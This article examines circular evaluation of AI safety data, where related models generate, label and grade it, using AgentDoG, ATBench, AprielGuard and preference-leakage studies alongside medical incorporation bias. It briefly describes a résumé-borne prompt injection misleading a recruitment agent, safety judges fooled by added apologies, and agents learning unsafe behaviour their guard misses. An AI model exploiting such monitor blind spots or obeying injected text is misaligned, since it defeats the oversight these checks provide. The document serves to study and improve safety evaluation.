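# Circular evaluation of safety data: when related AI models write, label and grade it

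## How one model family comes to write, label and grade safety data

Developers train and test large language models on safety data, which consists of prompts, replies and records of software agents at work, each labeled as safe or unsafe or with a category of harm. People used to do most of the labeling, but language models now do a large share of it and often write the data too. Evaluation becomes circular when the models that write the data, label it and grade the results are closely related, because the grader is then not independent of the data's source. If these models agree that a system is safe, it may be safe, or the models may share the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

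### Five roles

First, the taxonomy author decides what counts as harm and draws up the taxonomy, a list of harm categories that guides the later writing, labelling or grading. The generator is the model that writes the prompts, replies or agent records. The labeller, which can be a model, a person or a fixed rule, marks each item safe or unsafe or names its category. Developers then train a student on the labelled items. In safety work the student is often a guard model, a classifier that screens what users ask and what other models reply or do. Finally, a language model called the judge grades the student's outputs. A guard model doesn't need a judge because it outputs a simple verdict, which developers score against an answer key, the stored labels that count as correct.

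In practice, a laboratory has one strong model available and uses it to write and label the data, trains a smaller or newer relative on the result, and then grades that relative with the original model, though it could give each role to a different party. Models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the Claude, GPT or Gemini models, form a model family. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper on language models as judges, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) say that the generator and judge are typically closely related in alignment work, because practitioners use off-the-shelf models or earlier versions of the model being trained. This can lead to preference leakage, a bias in which the judge favours models that learned from its relatives.

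### Constitutional AI and the case for automation

Language models began labelling data for safety training in December 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (2022). They aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, showed a language model a prompt with two replies and one randomly drawn principle, and had it pick the less harmful reply. The resulting 182,831 comparisons replaced crowdworkers' harmlessness labels, though crowdworkers still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic's models had also written both replies in every harmlessness pair and 140,335 of the prompts, so one model family was already generator, labeller and student. Crowdworkers were still the judges. They compared the finished models in conversation more than 18,000 times and preferred the new assistant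 to models trained on human harm labels.

That last human step has since become optional. Chehbouni and colleagues list uses of model judges at nearly every stage of safety work: producing preference data, annotating it, attacking models to find their weak points, benchmarking them and filtering live traffic. The plainest reason is cost. Bai and colleagues point out that training on human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of human labels. A developer who changes the objective has to collect new ones, whereas a model can relabel everything under a reworded principle. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *ATBench* that real agent records can also be expensive, sensitive or unsafe to gather at scale.

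Another reason to use models is to spare content moderators some of the reading, which regularly includes material such as child sexual abuse. Chehbouni and colleagues accept this benefit but object that many of these workers depend on the income, and that better working conditions would address the harm more directly. Bai and colleagues worried that their own method meant "further automating (and quite possibly obscuring) decision making".

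### From taxonomy to trained guard: AgentDoG

AgentDoG, a set of guard models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a useful example because its developers published in detail how they built it. An AgentDoG model reads the whole record of an agent's work (the user's request, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' replies) and classifies it as safe or unsafe. It can also diagnose unsafe records. In *AgentDoG*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) base the diagnosis on three questions: where the risk entered (8 categories, such as an instruction hidden in a web page), how the agent failed (14, such as acting without the user's consent) and what harm followed (10, such as financial loss), for a total of 1,120 possible combinations.

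The software chooses the label for each record before the record is written. It draws one category from each list, then decides whether the agent will spot the risk and deal with it or fall for it. It also draws tools from a library of about 10,000 definitions. A planner uses these choices to set a task, a sequence of steps and the exact point at which the risk enters. Version 1.5, which the laboratory described later in the year in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), keeps this order.

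Separate components then write the record, without running any real tools. One writes the user's request. Another invents the tools' replies and inserts malicious content at the planned point. A third writes the agent's side, using the label as an instruction to have the agent catch the risk or miss it. Liu and colleagues describe a recruitment assistant that opens a résumé in which the applicant has hidden a false notice of successful validation. The assistant believes the notice and books the interview. In a safe version of this record, the assistant would ignore the notice and judge the résumé on its merits.

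A rule-based filter then removes records with malformed tool calls or missing turns. Next, a language model compares each remaining record with its assigned categories to check that the risk arrived through the planned channel, the agent failed in the planned way, and the planned harm is visible. In the January version, these checks removed about 48% of records.

The consistency check catches records that stray from their plan. It is much weaker against a plan based on a doubtful idea of what is unsafe, because the checking model works from the assigned label and checks only whether the record fits it. For example, the taxonomy lists "inefficient or wasteful execution" as a failure mode. A reader who considers waste poor work rather than a safety failure would dispute every label of that kind, and no consistency check would reveal the dispute.

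The version 1.5 training pool covers 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms, including risks the laboratory added that are specific to coding agents and to agents that keep their state between sessions. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, writes a step-by-step rationale for every record. A selection step then cuts the pool to about 1,000 records. It uses a small set of prompts, each paired with one reply that identifies the risk and one that misses it, to compute the direction in which a model's weights would move to favour the correct replies. Each record's score is the dot product of its training gradient with that direction, and the highest-scoring records are kept. The models trained on these records are three Qwen3.5 models, from Alibaba, and one Llama model, from Meta.

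The laboratory then ran the finished guard over 32,787 pairs of generated records, and 28,705 passed into the training set for an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B, which is also the base of one of the guards. The guard also supplied a safety score, S, for the agent's reinforcement learning. When a user's request was malicious, S was the entire reward. When the attack came through the environment, the reward was 0.25US + 0.25S + 0.5U, where U is success at the task. If both scores run from 0 to 1, half the maximum reward for an agent that finishes the task depends on the guard's score. The agent can therefore learn unsafe behaviour that the guard fails to detect without losing any reward.

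The software company ServiceNow worked in much the same way on the guard model in *AprielGuard* (2025). It had Mixtral-8x7B and some in-house uncensored models write unsafe examples for a taxonomy of 16 safety risks, then used a language model and keyword checks to remove examples that had turned out safe. The developers then had a model explain each label, using a prompt template chosen to suit that label, and checked that the explanation reached the same verdict. Because the explanations were produced to fit the labels, they add no evidence that the labels are right.

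### What the people in ATBench do

ATBench, the benchmark on which the laboratory tests AgentDoG, takes its records from essentially the same pipeline as AgentDoG's training data. Human annotators, who seem the natural remedy for circular evaluation, join late in the process. Under the benchmark's guidelines, they must give each record a verdict and assign each unsafe record one category per question.

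QwQ, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 voted on whether each of the 500 records in the first release was safe or unsafe. They all agreed on 273 records and split on 227. Two human experts independently reviewed each split record, and a third settled any disputes. People checked only a fifth of the unanimous records and confirmed all of those labels. But a mistake shared by all four models would produce a unanimous label, and finding no errors in about 55 records is still compatible with an error rate of around 5% among the unanimous records.

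Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote the 1,000 records in the second release. Five reviewers from the author team audited the labels that the pipeline had already set, with two reviewers checking each record. They changed 5 of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels and 165 of the finer labels across 129 unsafe records. Li and colleagues take the small number of safe-or-unsafe changes as a sign that those labels are stable. The number may also be small because reviewers tend to accept a plausible label that is already there.

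Their own figures give some support to the second reading. The reviewers changed 67 failure-mode labels, about 13% of the unsafe records. When three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe records independently, they disagreed with the final key on 33% of failure modes. Part of that disagreement is ordinary human error, and Li and colleagues attribute some of it to unclear boundaries between categories. The students did better on risk source and on harm, matching the key 84.7% of the time. There is no comparable figure for the safe-or-unsafe verdict, because all 50 records were already labelled unsafe. ATBench therefore has a better key than AgentDoG's training set, though not one that people produced from scratch.

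### Four links that close the loop

Circularity can enter through a shared taxonomy, a shared answer key, a shared generator and judge, or filtering by a related model. The first two are fully present in AgentDoG, at least in version 1.5, and the other two are partly present.

When developers use the same taxonomy of harms to plan the training data and organise the test, any harm it omits is missing from both, and the test scores will not show the gap. AgentDoG and ATBench use the same three questions and largely the same categories. The laboratory also tested its guards on outside benchmarks, such as R-Judge, that do not share this taxonomy.

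When one process supplies both the training labels and the test labels, a model that has learned the process's errors scores higher for repeating them. The two sets of labels are closely linked for AgentDoG 1.5, because 995 of the 1,000 verdicts in the larger ATBench came from the pipeline itself. The link was weaker for the first version, whose test labels came from the four-model vote and the human review. The developers also kept the tools in that first test separate from the tools in training, which stops a guard from relying on familiar tools but doesn't correct mistaken labels.

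The vote created another kind of shared answer key, because three of the four models that voted were then tested against it. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 87.2% and QwQ only 63.0%. On the larger release, where it had no vote, GPT-5.2 fell to 69.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash, which voted on neither release, scored about the same on both (75.6% and 76.4%). Losing its vote may have contributed to GPT-5.2's fall, but harder records must explain a good part of it, because Qwen3-235B never voted either and fell further, from 84.6% to 59.2%.

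In AgentDoG, the generator and judge are mostly not the same model. ATBench scores the guard by comparing its verdicts with the answer key, without using a language model as a grader. A weaker link appears when the guard scores an agent that is a tuned Qwen3.5, because three of the guard's four sizes are also tuned Qwen3.5 models. How much this relationship matters is an empirical question, and ATBench gives a small reason not to assume the answer. A sister version of the model that wrote the records scored 59.2% on the test, where guessing gets about 50%. Being related to the model that wrote the records does little to help a grader match the labels when they come from a plan it never sees.

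Filtering by a related model means that a model related to the generator, the student or the judge screens the data. Its errors remove good items or leave bad ones in, and the remaining set looks cleaner than it is. The clearest case in AgentDoG is again the guard that screened training data for an agent with the same base model.

### Measuring a labeller

How much harm a link does depends on the kind of error that passes along it. A judge is reliable if its verdicts are consistent, for example if it gives one agent record the same verdict on ten readings. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A judge that passes harmful replies whenever they contain an apology is not valid, even if its verdicts are consistent. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an added apology could lead safety judges to call unsafe content harmless. Chehbouni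 and colleagues describe random error as a failure of reliability and systematic error as a failure of validity. Repeated readings reduce random error but not systematic error.

Two rates describe the errors of a labeller that marks items safe or unsafe. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of unsafe items that it flags, so a guard that flags 87 of 100 unsafe records has a sensitivity of 0.87. Specificity is the share of safe items that it does not flag, so a guard that wrongly flags 10 of 100 harmless prompts has a specificity of 0.90. A guard can easily score high on one and low on the other. In *AprielGuard*'s test on agent workflows, Google's ShieldGemma-9B had a specificity of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.03 because it flagged almost nothing. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B flagged 86% of the unsafe workflows but also 83% of the safe ones. *AprielGuard* reports 0.77 and 0.98 for ServiceNow's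 own model, on a test that ServiceNow built.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what luck would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random in its own usual proportions of safe and unsafe. Suppose each marks 90% of prompts safe. Their expected chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. The human agreement figures for ATBench are raw percentages without this correction. Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so two related models that mark the same harmful replies safe will have a high kappa partly because they make the same mistakes.

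## What measurement theory predicts when the judge shares the answer key's errors

When every label is a yes or a no, three numbers are enough to calculate how far shared mistakes can move a score. Out of all test items, *a* is the share that the judge gets wrong, *b* is the share that the answer key gets wrong, and *c* is the share that both get wrong. "Wrong" means different from the correct label, which the people running a circular evaluation can't see.

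### The agreement formula

The judge and the key agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because with only two labels two wrong answers must match. At least one of them is wrong on *a* + *b* − *c* of the items (subtracting *c* avoids counting the shared mistakes twice), so both are right on 1 − *a* − *b* + *c*. Adding the shared mistakes gives

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - a - b + 2c$$

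The formula applies equally to a guard model whose verdicts developers compare with a key. It needs a small change for finer labels, such as ATBench's failure modes, because two wrong answers can then differ, and only identical mistakes add to agreement.

How large *c* is depends on how closely the two sets of mistakes are related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give each judge an error indicator, which is 1 on every item where the judge departs from a trusted label and 0 elsewhere. The error correlation, φ (phi), is the ordinary correlation between two such indicators:

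$$\phi = \frac{c - ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = ab + \phi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

The product *ab* is the overlap expected by chance. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of items and the key on 10%. If their errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of items, so agreement is 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.04 = 74%. The square root equals 0.12, so at φ = 0.6 the overlap rises to 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 9.2%, and agreement rises to 88.4%, although the judge's true accuracy is 80% in both cases.

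In this example φ can't exceed about 0.67, because the judge can't share more mistakes than the key contains. φ can reach 1 only when the two labellers have equal error rates.

### When agreement overstates accuracy

The judge's true accuracy is 1 − *a*. Subtracting it from the agreement leaves 2*c* − *b*, so agreement overstates accuracy when *c* is more than half of *b*, meaning the judge repeats more than half of the key's mistakes. If the judge repeats less than half of them, agreement understates its accuracy. In the example, agreement equals accuracy at φ = 0.25.

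Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.56 among three leading judges from different companies, each about 92% accurate. If one judge's answers were used as the key to grade another, the second would repeat roughly 60% of the first's mistakes, and its agreement with the key would overstate its accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

That distortion is small because *c* lies between 0 and *b*, so the gap between agreement and accuracy can't exceed *b* in either direction. A key with 2% errors can't move the overall score by more than two points, however closely related the models are. But nobody knows *b* without checking the key independently, and a gap of a few points is often enough to reorder a leaderboard. The table below applies the formula to several models, all scored against a key with 10% errors.

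| Model under test | True accuracy | Share of the key's mistakes it repeats | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Unrelated errors | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Unrelated errors | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| φ = 0.25 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| φ = 0.6 | 80% | 92% | 88.4% |
| Copies the key exactly | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The last row describes a student that repeats every error in the key and makes no others. Its *a*, *b* and *c* are equal, so agreement is 1 − 2*b* + 2*b* = 100% whatever *b* is. The flawless model in the first row loses ten points because it is right where the key is wrong. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), a paper about search engines, likewise points out that an evaluation against any key, human or machine, can't distinguish a system that is better than the key from one that is worse.

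The related model with 80% accuracy also scores higher than the unrelated one with 90%, so a developer choosing by score would pick the model that makes twice as many mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A model that makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the key must score below its true accuracy, because it loses credit for correct answers on more than half of the questions the key gets wrong and can gain undeserved credit only on the rest.

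Overall agreement can also look about right while sensitivity and specificity are badly off. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) considered a medical test and a reference standard that both have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8, with moderately correlated errors. Measured against that standard, the test's sensitivity comes out too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of its specificity.

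The same figures can also describe a guard model on live traffic, where harmful requests are rare. If 10 of 100 prompts are harmful, the key correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the harmless ones. The guard rightly passes many of those 18, but the evaluation counts each pass as a miss. With φ at 0.4 within each group, the guard's sensitivity therefore appears to be 63% instead of its true 80%, and its specificity appears to be 87%. The guard and the key agree on 80.8% of prompts overall, which is almost exactly the guard's true accuracy.

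### Incorporation bias in medicine

Doctors have long had to judge a new test, called the index test, against an accepted diagnosis, called the gold standard, that may itself be wrong. Incorporation bias arises when the index test's result helps determine who counts as having the disease. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that this bias raises both sensitivity and specificity. One of their examples is a study of how well troponin T, a protein in the blood, predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised level of troponin T.

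The bias can also arise when the expert making the diagnosis sees the evidence being evaluated. In another study that Kohn and colleagues discuss, two cardiologists decided which patients had acute heart failure. The researchers hid the result of the blood test they were studying but left the chest X-rays in the files. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, but this mainly reflected the cardiologists' reliance on the X-rays.

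The reviewers who audited ATBench's labels were in a similar position, since they started from the pipeline's verdicts. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate and reviewers adopt its verdict on half the items. On the other half they decide for themselves and are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the judge's errors. Agreement is 100% on the first half and, by the formula, 74% on the second, so the judge scores 87% overall.

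A biased study can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of scans used to detect blocked or broken brain shunts (tubes that drain fluid from the skull) in children. The gold standard was a neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the surgeons had almost certainly looked at the scans. The scans still performed poorly, and since their true performance was probably worse, the study's negative conclusion was safe. They add that incorporation bias really matters when the results are excellent. A guard's high score is suspect for the same reason if its own verdicts helped to set the labels.

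The index test and the diagnosis can share mistakes even when the test doesn't influence the diagnosis. Kohn and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, an imperfect gold standard, or "copper standard". They report that unrelated errors lower the index test's apparent sensitivity and specificity, while correlated errors, which are more common, usually raise them. Walter and colleagues' calculations show that correlated errors don't always raise these estimates.

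In one example, 27 of 212 patients with a severe cough had whooping cough according to the combined tests. A genetic test called PCR detected 10 of the 27, a true sensitivity of 37%, and a bacterial culture detected 8. Measured against the culture alone, PCR found 5 of 8 cases, an apparent sensitivity of 62.5%. If the two tests had missed patients independently, PCR would have found about 3 of those 8. The rise therefore comes from the tests tending to miss the same patients, though eight patients are too few to estimate its size precisely.

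Kohn and colleagues attribute such shared misses to mild or early cases, which are hard for both tests to detect. In safety data, a veiled request for help with a crime may be similarly hard to detect. Unrelated judges could then make correlated errors simply because the same items are hard for all of them.

The standard advice in medicine is to make the diagnosis and read the test independently of each other. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* reviews why many tests proved worthless after initial optimism, and lists the lack of this independence among the causes.

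### A grader that can also compete

Research on search engines has a purer case of circularity. Researchers test a search system on a fixed set of queries, using a key, traditionally written by human assessors, that records how relevant each passage is to each query. In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues scored 75 systems entered in TREC, a long-running series of shared retrieval tests, using both human keys and keys from UMBRELA, a grader built on a language model. The systems ranked in much the same order under both, and the researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace the human assessors.

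Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that grading and searching are the same task. Both a grader and a search system predict how relevant a passage is to a query, and the search system uses that prediction to sort its results. TREC lets entrants use any automatic method, so an entrant could run the official grader as the last step of its search system and, in principle, get a perfect score. That entrant is the exact copyist in the table above. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, give an older equivalent. If the top ten results of BM25, a classic keyword-matching formula, defined what was relevant, BM25's top ten would always be counted as relevant.

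One team pooled results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and ordered its entry mainly by the model's preferences. This approximation was enough to place the entry 5th under the official grader, UMBRELA, but the human assessors ranked it 28th.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They re-sorted every entry by UMBRELA's own labels and scored the results with both UMBRELA's key and the human one. They compared the two resulting rankings mainly by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of systems alike and −1 when they order every pair oppositely. Among the 60 leading systems, tau fell from about 0.84 for the original entries to 0.63 after the re-sorting, which means the share of pairs that the two keys ordered differently rose from about 8% to 18%. Twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above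 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's key on NDCG, a measure that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human key.

Human labels showed that the re-sorting consistently improved the systems, so the high scores reflected some real progress. But UMBRELA's scores no longer showed how good the systems were or which was best. Among the top five, its ranking was closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking itself (tau −0.40), although this result rests on only ten pairs of systems and 27 human-judged queries.

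Human answer keys also contain mistakes, and those mistakes also limit what a test can measure, but human and automatic grading differ in *c*. A search system has much less opportunity to copy a human assessor's particular errors, because it can't call the assessor in the middle of a query as it can a language model. Its developers may build in calls to the model without any intent to cheat.

It is less clear how closely related the models must be before circularity matters. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an automatic grader for long reports and ran it on a test designed to expose circularity. The grader performed well when they tied its questions to source documents and used a model from a different family.

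### Inferring the truth from votes alone

An evaluator without a trusted answer key might try to estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of votes. Statisticians do this with latent-class models, which treat the true class of each item as hidden. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for medical records in which several observers might be mistaken. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, for instance the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then revises the labels, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

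Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. Two yes-or-no tests sort each population into four groups, whose sizes give three independent numbers per population, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: each test's false-positive and false-negative rates, and each population's rate of disease.

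They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from an American school district and a sanatorium. It estimated the tests' false-negative rates at 3.4% and 3.1%. An earlier study had found rates of 3.0% and 3.3% in patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis.

Both methods assume that observers' mistakes are independent of each other, given an item's true label. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two skin tests hardly fit that description, so a violation need not always ruin the estimates. Under this assumption, two observers agree more often than chance only because both track the true label, so the model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. If they agree because they share mistakes, the model overestimates their accuracy.

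The agreement formula shows how badly this can go. Suppose three judges label a test set in which half the items are unsafe, and each judge errs equally often on safe and unsafe items. Two are relatives with 20% errors each and an error correlation of 0.6. The third is unrelated to them and has 10% errors. The relatives agree with each other on 87.2% of items, and each agrees with the third judge on 74%. If errors were independent, *c* would equal *ab*, and the formula would become

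$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (1-2a)(1-2b)$$

Three judges form three pairs, which give three such equations for the three error rates. Solving them puts each relative's accuracy at 93% and the third judge's at 78%. The true figures are 80% and 90% respectively, so the method ranks the best judge as the worst. These wrong estimates fit the votes perfectly, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found the same pattern, in which two observers with dependent errors appeared more accurate than they were and a third appeared less accurate.

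A more careful model can include the dependence. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, add a covariance term to the probability that two tests give the same result, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. But each term is another unknown, and the test results may contain too little information to estimate them all. In their example, doctors had tested 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada for an intestinal worm. A stool examination was positive for 25% and a blood test for 77%. The results fit a true rate of 25% if the stool examination was perfect, 77% if the blood test was, and many other values equally well. The true rate is uncertain in this way even if the two tests' errors are independent, and the covariance terms make it more so.

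Classical methods that allow for dependence between tests need at least four tests. When there are fewer, Dendukuri and Joseph fill in the missing information with prior estimates of each test's accuracy, based on earlier studies and clinical opinion. Their results depend heavily on those estimates even when the sample is very large, so collecting more votes from the same two judges wouldn't remove the estimates' influence.

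In the simulations in *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), however, bias was generally small when some other characteristic of the patients moderately affected both tests. Dependence between the tests reached its maximum when a yes-or-no characteristic affected both very strongly. A blind spot shared by a whole model family, such as a type of harm that none of its members recognises, may be closer to that extreme.

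In *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, Torrance‐Rynard likewise reports that ignoring dependence often causes little bias, but that the bias can be more serious when a disease is rare and the tests raise many false alarms, as in population screening. A guard model that screens ordinary traffic for rare harmful requests may well face those conditions. An evaluator can't tell from votes alone whether it does, but can find out by counting the shared mistakes in a sample of items with independently established labels.

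## Experiments that train models on data from the judge's relatives

A student model can pick up the style and format of the model that generated its training data (the generator), along with the content, and a judge related to the generator may give higher scores for that style and format. *Preference Leakage* tests whether this happens. Li, Sun and colleagues posted the first version in February 2025. Their revision, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changes one score and reverses one conclusion.

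The researchers had GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. They trained two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers, which gave three student models per base. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students' answers in pairs on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

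### The preference leakage score

Students built on the same base differ only in which model wrote their training answers. When the GPT-4o and Gemini students based on Mistral met on AlpacaEval, the GPT-4o judge preferred the GPT-4o student 55.1% of the time, but the Gemini judge preferred it only 36.8% of the time. The preference leakage score (PLS) turns such disagreements into one number:

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i)-AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)}+\frac{WR(j,j)-AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right)$$

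Here *WR*(*i*, *j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of model *i*, and *AVG*(*i*, *j*) is the mean of *WR*(*i*, *i*) and *WR*(*i*, *j*), which is that student's average over the two judges. The GPT-4o student averages 45.95%. AlpacaEval has no ties, so the Gemini student's win rates are 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, an average of 54.05%. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1-45.95}{45.95}+\frac{63.2-54.05}{54.05}\right) = \frac{0.199+0.169}{2} = 18.4\%$$

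This matches the published value. In the first version, Li and colleagues defined *WR*(*i*, *j*) the other way round, as judge *i*'s verdict on student *j*. Under that definition, *AVG* is one judge's average over both students, which is always 50% when there are no ties, and the result is 18.3%.

For evenly matched students, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates, which is 18.3 percentage points in this example. It measures how much more each judge favors its own student than the other judge does, but it can't show which judge is biased.

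Scores on Arena-Hard are generally higher, and Li and colleagues suggest that its harder questions may be the reason. Ties also contribute, because the published scores count only outright wins, which makes the averages in the denominators smaller. The published score for the same two students is 28.7%, but it falls to 17.7%, slightly less than on AlpacaEval, if each tie counts as half a win. The same change lowers the Qwen students' score from 37.1% to 25.6%, so ties explain only part of the difference there.

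### Which judges favoured their students

The table shows each pair's score averaged over the two benchmarks. The ICLR version added the pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

| Generators that also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
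| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A judge unrelated to either student helps show where a gap between the related judges comes from. On AlpacaEval, the Llama judge gave the GPT-4o student a 49.5% win rate against the Gemini student. Compared with that result, GPT-4o favoured its own student by 5.6 points and Gemini favoured its own by 12.7. When the Llama and Gemini students were compared, the Llama judge gave the Llama student 39.5%, less than the 43.1% it received from GPT-4o, while the Gemini judge gave it 22.6%. If GPT-4o is unbiased between these two students, the Gemini judge's bias accounts for all of the pair's 19.8% score on AlpacaEval.

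Human judgments provide a better reference. Three annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The annotators agreed with each other 78.6% of the time on average. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named student won.

| Students compared | People | GPT-4o judge | Gemini judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
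| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 17.1% | 39.0% |

On average, a judge gave its own student about 6 points more than people did. Gemini gave its student 13 points more in one comparison and 19 more in the other, while GPT-4o gave its student between 5 and 6 points more in both. Llama gave its student 3 points more in one comparison and 10 points less in the other.

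These votes are weaker evidence of leakage than they may appear. With 100 questions, the human figures have a margin of error of about 10 points. Judges also disagreed with people when their own student was not in the comparison. Gemini, for example, gave the GPT-4o student 14 points more against the Llama student than people did. Verdicts differed from the human ones by an average of 9 points both in the six comparisons that included the judge's own student and in the three that did not. However, in five of those six, the judge favoured its own student more than people did, which points to leakage.

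### The pairs without leakage

The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed no clear leakage with either base model. The researchers recomputed the Arena-Hard scores on 10,000 random resamples of the questions and couldn't distinguish this pair's scores from zero, while the scores for the two pairs with Gemini were clearly above zero. Rewording the judges' instructions alone moved the Mistral score on Arena-Hard from −1.5% to 4.5%. The paper's first version reported −6.7% instead of −1.5%, but applying the ICLR formula to the win rates in that version gives −1.5%.

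In the first version, Li and colleagues argued that GPT-4 already favours Llama models, that Llama's students inherit this advantage, and that it cancels out GPT-4o's preference for its own student. They cited an older set of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 to various other models 79.5% of the time, while people did so 73.6% of the time. The ICLR version omits this explanation.

The human votes only partly support this explanation. When the Llama student faced Gemini's student, GPT-4o gave the Llama student 10 points more than people did. But the comparison that needs explaining is the one against GPT-4o's own student, and there GPT-4o gave the Llama student 32.2%, less than the 38% people gave it. A simpler possibility is that Llama has little bias towards its students, so the score comes only from GPT-4o's modest bias. That would also fit the lack of leakage between Llama and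 Claude.

### How relatedness and training change the bias

Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships between generator and judge. The two can be the same model, as in the main experiment. One can inherit from the other, by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs. Or they can belong to the same model family. The researchers tested each relationship, and two other ways of teaching the student, on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

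| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model generates and judges, and the student trains on its answers | 23.6% |
| Generator inherits from the judge and answers the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator inherits from the judge and answers new prompts | 22.3% |
| Judge is a different model from the generator's series | 8.9% |
| Judge is from an older series in the same family | 2.8% |
| Student learns from the generator's choices between two answers | 5.2% |
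| Student sees four of the generator's answers as examples, without training | −2.7% |

The inheritance test placed another model between the judge and the student. A Mistral model that had learned from the judge's answers wrote new answers, and a fresh Mistral student trained on those. Most of the bias remained, so a developer can't prevent leakage simply by adding an intermediate model that learned from the judge.

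Using another member of the family as the judge reduced the score much more. With GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the generators, the score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the second drop to differences in design and training data. But the older models are also weaker, and a judge that chooses more randomly brings both students' win rates closer to 50%, which by itself lowers the score. The 2.8% is therefore poor evidence that distant relatives are safe to use as judges.

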